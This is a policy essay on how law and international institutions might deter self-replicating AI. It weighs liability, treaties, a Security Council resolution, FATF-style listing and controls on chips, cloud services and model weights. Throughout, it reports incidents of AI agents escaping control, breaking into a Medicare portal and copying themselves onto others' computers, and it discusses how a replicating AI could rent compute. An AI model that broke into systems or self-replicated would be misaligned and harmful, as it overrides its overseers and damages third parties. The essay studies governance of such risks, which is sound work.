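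In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that if liability depends on intent, people could avoid liability by letting software act for them, because software has no intent. They propose judging AI systems by objective standards, such as whether a reasonable person would have behaved that way, and holding the people and companies behind them responsible. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues go further and propose designing AI agents to refuse to break important laws. Such a duty applies before any harm occurs, so a prosecutor or regulator could act on a badly built agent before it escapes.

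Strict liability, which Gabriel Weil argues for in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would go further still. A developer would pay for the harm a dangerous system did, however careful the developer had been, much as a company that uses explosives pays for a neighbour's broken windows. The main weakness is that a replicating AI could do more damage than any company could pay for, and a developer has little reason to worry about losses beyond its own bankruptcy. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. The Medicare incident might qualify, but a court would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that didn't happen.

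Strict liability is much harder to defend in criminal law. Sending an engineer to prison for something she neither intended nor could have foreseen would be unjust. It might also make everyone less safe, because a company might prefer not to look for dangerous behavior if finding it could lead to a prison sentence. Companies test for dangerous skills before release, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its own records of "billions" of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The count of more than 80 incidents in California's complaint also came from OpenAI, and other laboratories will have noticed how the state used it.

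That is a good argument against punishing what nobody could foresee, but a weaker one for leaving everything to the companies. OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tips from the public. According to KPBS, it also admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A legislature could require prompt reports and promise lighter treatment to companies that make them, so that a company would be better off reporting an incident than staying silent. Pusateri's point that every major laboratory has the same problem makes OpenAI look less unusual, but it also means that after 2026 no large developer can easily claim that an escape was unforeseeable.

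An offence of recklessly letting an AI system copy itself onto other people's computers would cover developers who knowingly took that risk. A prosecutor would have to prove that particular people knew of it, perhaps using internal warnings or records of earlier escapes. The offence would not cover developers who took every reasonable precaution. Strict civil liability seems better for those cases, since it would compensate victims without treating anyone as a criminal.

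Information Age reports that Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Even if the legislation includes such an offence, it would normally apply only to later acts, not to the agent's entry into the Medicare portal in June 2026.

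## How could a worldwide ban avoid leaving a country uncovered?

A worldwide ban will probably leave at least one country uncovered, even if each country is very likely to pass an adequate law. Suppose that each of the 193 members of the United Nations has a 99 percent chance of passing an adequate law against replicating AI, independently of the others. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^193, or about 14 percent, so the chance that at least one country lacks an adequate law is about 86 percent.

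The 99 percent figure is invented, and it is generous, since the Budapest Convention has only 82 parties after almost 25 years. The table shows how the chance of at least one gap changes with that figure and the number of countries that matter.

| Chance that each country has an adequate law | 10 countries | 50 countries | 193 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 86% |
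| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

To bring the chance of a gap among 193 countries down to 10 percent, each country would need a 99.95 percent chance of getting its law right.

### What the sum leaves out

Countries copy laws from each other and from international models, as the Philippine Congress did for the trade provisions of the E-Commerce Act. If all 193 countries adopted one text that had a 99 percent chance of being adequate, the chance of a gap anywhere would be 1 percent, compared with 86 percent if each country independently wrote a law with the same chance of being adequate. But a gap in the shared text would leave all 193 countries uncovered, so the average number of uncovered countries is about two in both cases.

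The calculation also treats every country alike, but a gap matters only where somebody can build or run a self-replicating AI. If only ten countries had the necessary people and machines, the first column would be the relevant one.

Whether the offender can choose a country matters even more. De Guzman was in the Philippines because he lived there, not because of its laws. Suppose each of about 195 countries independently has a 1 percent chance of lacking a law. A student who stays at home then has a 1 percent chance of living in a country without one. Someone willing to move, or to set up a company abroad, has an 86 percent chance of finding at least one such country. Hackers on the forum that Hui and colleagues quoted were already comparing countries in this way around 2010.

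An uncovered country could also shelter copies of the AI. If an AI installs itself on servers there, the police need legal authority to seize the servers or order them offline, and they may not have it if self-replicating AI isn't a crime in that country. The Philippine internet provider that hosted the Love Bug's password stealer removed it without waiting for a law, but not every hosting company would do the same.

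### A treaty with common offences

A treaty could require its members to make AI self-replication a crime, as the Budapest Convention does for hacking. Most draft agreements to prevent superintelligence are treaties, including the one by Scher and colleagues and the earlier *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how far this method can get. It took more than a decade to negotiate, opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It now has 193 parties, as many as the UN has members, but North Korea has never joined. Article VII requires each party to use its criminal law to apply the treaty's prohibitions to people on its territory and to its own citizens abroad.

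After joining a treaty, a country must still pass the laws it requires. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, still reports each year on how far its members have passed the laws that Article VII requires. The report by OPCW (2022) appeared 25 years after the convention took effect, and it was meant partly to plan help for members that had not finished. So even a treaty that nearly every country has joined can have members that lack the criminal offences it requires.

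Chemical weapons may also be easier to ban than self-replicating AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a paper on building controls into AI chips, draws lessons from the convention but warns that every such comparison has significant limitations. One difference is that inspectors can visit a chemical plant and count its tanks, while an AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes.

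### An order from the Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind all member states, including those that would never sign a treaty. It did this on 28 April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws against private groups making, acquiring or passing on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the aim was to fill gaps in existing rules on such weapons.

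President George W. Bush told the General Assembly in 2003 that the United States would seek such a resolution. American diplomats circulated a draft among the Security Council's five permanent members that December, and the Council adopted it unanimously about four months later. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding duties in response to a threat to peace. The resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), begins by affirming that the spread of these weapons is such a threat.

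But a Council resolution doesn't change any country's criminal code. Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective laws" but leaves the wording and penalties to each country. In a country that ignored it, a judge would have no law to apply, like a Philippine judge in May 2000. A country could also comply but set a penalty too light for extradition, as it could under the Budapest Convention.

The Council had asked states to report on their laws within six months. In 2022, eighteen years later, it was still calling on "all States that have not yet presented a first report" to send one, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. A first report requires little, since a government can simply list the laws it has. The Council also ordered full reviews of how well states were carrying out the resolution, the first to take place before December 2027.

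Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues for extending Resolution 1540 to the ways AI could help people develop or spread weapons of mass destruction. That would cover someone who used a model to design a pathogen, but not someone whose model copied itself onto a million computers and did nothing else.

To pass a resolution on replicating AI, the Security Council would first have to treat such AI as a threat to peace, which is no longer far-fetched. On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the ambassadors that AI agents had taken "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". *AI chiefs press UN for global safety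 rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that France called for an international framework and China for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation.

But the United States has a veto, and its representative, Michael Kratsios, said it "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* adds that he urged other governments to regulate for their own people, as the United States would for its own. If every country did that separately, the result would be much like the 193 independent chances in the calculation above.

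Resolution 1540 might still offer a compromise. It was an American idea, it created no inspectorate, and it left every parliament to write its own law. A government that objects to global institutions could find that easier to accept than a treaty with an agency that sets limits on AI training. The US government has shown no sign yet of seeing it this way. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, again asked the Council for common baselines and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. Kratsios had rejected something close to that kind of oversight.

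### Lists of deficient countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, gets countries to change their laws without a treaty or a binding order. It sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, sends assessors to check how countries apply them, and publicly names those that do badly. Countries on its "grey list" have agreed to fix their weaknesses by a deadline, while the "blacklist" is for the worst cases.

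The pressure comes mostly from banks. A foreign bank may check payments to and from a grey-listed country more closely, which makes them slower and more expensive. But according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), a listing doesn't oblige American banks, whose duties come from American law, to investigate every customer with a link to the country.

The Philippines has felt this pressure. FATF put the country on its first list of uncooperative countries in June 2000, the same month Estrada signed the E-Commerce Act. Facing a deadline for countermeasures, Congress passed a law against money laundering fifteen months later, in September 2001. A full law on computer crime, which no such body was demanding, took twelve years.

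Recent cases suggest that listing leads governments to reform when they want to get off the list. Côte d'Ivoire joined FATF's grey list in October 2024 and left two years later, after strengthening bank supervision and increasing prosecutions, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Three other jurisdictions left the same day, which cut the list to 18 from the 22 named in June in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026).

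The results are poorer elsewhere:

- Iran, on the blacklist together with North Korea and Myanmar, still has to be told to make terrorist financing a crime, as The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports. That is an offence gap in one of the countries under the heaviest pressure.
- Iraq returned to the grey list in June 2026, eight years after leaving FATF's monitoring, according to Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list*.
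- In the world's least developed countries, assessors rated 84 percent of the outcomes they examined as having low effectiveness. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, gave the figure in The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

The last figure matters most for a worldwide ban, because it concerns what the laws achieve in practice. A poor country can copy a good statute in a few weeks, but it can't get trained investigators that way. The NBI of 2000, with its ten computers, would probably have scored badly too.

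Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe an organisation that would set safety standards and might monitor whether countries adopt and enforce them, as FATF and the UN's aviation and shipping agencies do. They note that future rules may limit access to powerful AI in countries that govern it inadequately. Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International governance of civilian AI*, propose that an international body certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries could refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries or to buy products made with AI from them.

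Little of what such a list would need exists yet. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into five tiers. A country reaches the top tier for AI agents if it has rules, limits on permissions, human oversight, records of what agents do, and some regulatory action. The tiers resemble FATF's assessments, but a low grade has no consequences. The report assesses cross-border enforcement through public searches, whereas FATF sends people to the country to check. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviews the systems for aviation, shipping and public health and concludes that AI governance can't simply copy any of them.

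Banks give FATF its leverage because nearly every country needs to send and receive money. The equivalent for AI would be access to chips, cloud services and new models. A government that wants data centres would take the threat of losing access seriously. A country without data centres would lose less, and a student there with a downloaded model would lose nothing. Hospitals and schools that use foreign AI services might be affected most.

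### Trying people for acts abroad

Any country can extend its own ban to acts committed elsewhere without other countries' agreement, so in theory one country's law could cover the whole world. In practice, that country can do little to enforce the ban while the suspect stays in a country that won't hand him over, as American prosecutors would have found in de Guzman's case.

It works better against companies. A large AI developer has customers, offices and bank accounts in many countries, and any of these can give it a reason to obey foreign law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to developers anywhere that offer their models on the European market. The November index also counts enforcement against foreign AI providers as part of a country's capacity to govern AI. But foreign law is nearly as hard to enforce against a company that sells nothing abroad as against a person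 who never travels.

Under the treaties on aircraft hijacking and torture, a member country that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors, even if the act happened in another country. Under a similar rule for replicating AI, someone who released a system from an uncovered country would be safe there but could be arrested almost everywhere else. That might deter a person with an international career, but it would have had little effect on de Guzman, who had never had a passport.

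An extraterritorial ban can also be unfair. Hijacking a plane is obviously a crime, but it is much less obvious that the law requires a written limit on how many copies an AI agent may start. A programmer who did something legal at home could be arrested on holiday under a foreign statute she had never heard of. That might technically satisfy the legality principle, but she had little chance of knowing that the law applied to her. The ban is easier to defend if it covers only plainly harmful releases, such as putting copies on other people's computers without their consent.

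### Chips, cloud services and model weights

The remaining approach is to make a replicating AI harder to build or run, regardless of the law where the offender lives. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares this to keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. Under its plan, governments would make sure that AI chips go to legitimate users, protect research and model weights from theft, and require safeguards in AI systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions coordinated export controls, security requirements and restrictions on open-source models as possible subjects for international agreements.

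Advanced chips are the easiest thing to control because only a few companies can make them. Rules in the countries where those companies and their suppliers work can affect buyers everywhere, so a few countries' laws can partly substitute for laws in all 193 UN member countries. Governments can also impose such rules quickly. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China through an order from one government department.

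But smugglers evade these controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must also track chips already in use, because the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, not on their share of the total. They want governments to find these chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and informers. They reject a voluntary register because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

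The plan depends on the United States and China leading it together. At the UN in September, President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. The two governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. That would be useful in an outbreak, but it would require much less cooperation than joint inspections of data centres.

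Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, could check who their customers are. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that they keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says identity checks on customers are well suited to national regulation, and suggests that countries could harmonise these rules without a treaty, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does with rules against money laundering.

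Identity checks would be useful against replication, because an AI that can't break into a computer has to rent one. They were among the steps that models struggled with in the RepliBench tests of April 2025. But a cloud company in a country that doesn't require the checks could advertise that fact, and the AI or its owner would rent there. Refusing to sell chips to such companies would help, if they didn't already have enough.

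Controls on model weights work only until the weights are public. A company can guard its weights against theft, but once it publishes them or they are stolen, nobody can recall the copies.

### Does every country need a law?

The argument for covering only a few countries is that the most capable systems are expensive to build. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, and most of the companies that can afford them are American or Chinese. If laws in a few countries bind all of those companies, the penal code of a country without a large data centre seems to matter little. If only ten countries are relevant, and each has the same 99 percent chance of having no gap, the chance of a gap in at least one is about 10 percent.

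Scher and colleagues think that a coalition led by the United States and China could persuade nearly all other countries to join and suppress dangerous projects in the rest. But they insist that the halt must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

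Even that could be optimistic. The same authors cite research finding that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the hundredfold gap between their limit on training and their threshold for monitoring would close in a little over four years. After that, a training run below the monitoring threshold could produce a model that today would take more computation than the limit allows. This is why they also want to restrict research. If the trend continued, they write, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

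All of this concerns building a model, but people who want universal coverage point out that a replicating AI only has to run. The proposed agreement would leave up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and the paper estimates that 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. One chip is enough to run gpt-oss-120B. DeepSeek-R1, a larger Chinese model that is also free to download, has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes as released. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so nine chips could store the model and a few more would provide the extra memory needed to run it. That is still below the monitoring limit, and a small company or university in almost any country could afford to buy the chips or rent them by the hour.

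The hardware argument for limited coverage therefore applies to building the most capable models, but not to running slightly older ones. How much older depends on the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that this lag was about three months on average, down from closer to a year in its estimate a year earlier. These estimates depend on the choice of tests, and the 2025 one is over a year old, so it may no longer hold. A model that does well on exam questions may also be much worse at breaking into computers and keeping itself running.

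Suppose a closed model becomes able to replicate reliably on the open internet, and an open model can do the same a year later. Within that year, legal gaps would go from mattering in a handful of countries to mattering in nearly all of them. Côte d'Ivoire needed two years to satisfy FATF, and the UN cybercrime convention has received three ratifications in about the same time. Of the instruments that bind every country, only a Security Council resolution has been fast enough, and even then many countries took years to report on their laws.

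Defenders of limited coverage can reasonably propose keeping the dangerous weights from becoming public. Only a company that can train such a model can publish it, so a rule against publication would have to bind the same few companies in the same few countries. The rule would harm independent researchers, who rely on open models to study how AI works, and people in poorer countries who use open models when they can't afford closed ones. It would also have to stop thieves from releasing weights, as well as governments that see an advantage in giving models away. And it could come too late for some models, because people already have copies and nobody can be sure what those copies will be able to do with better tools.
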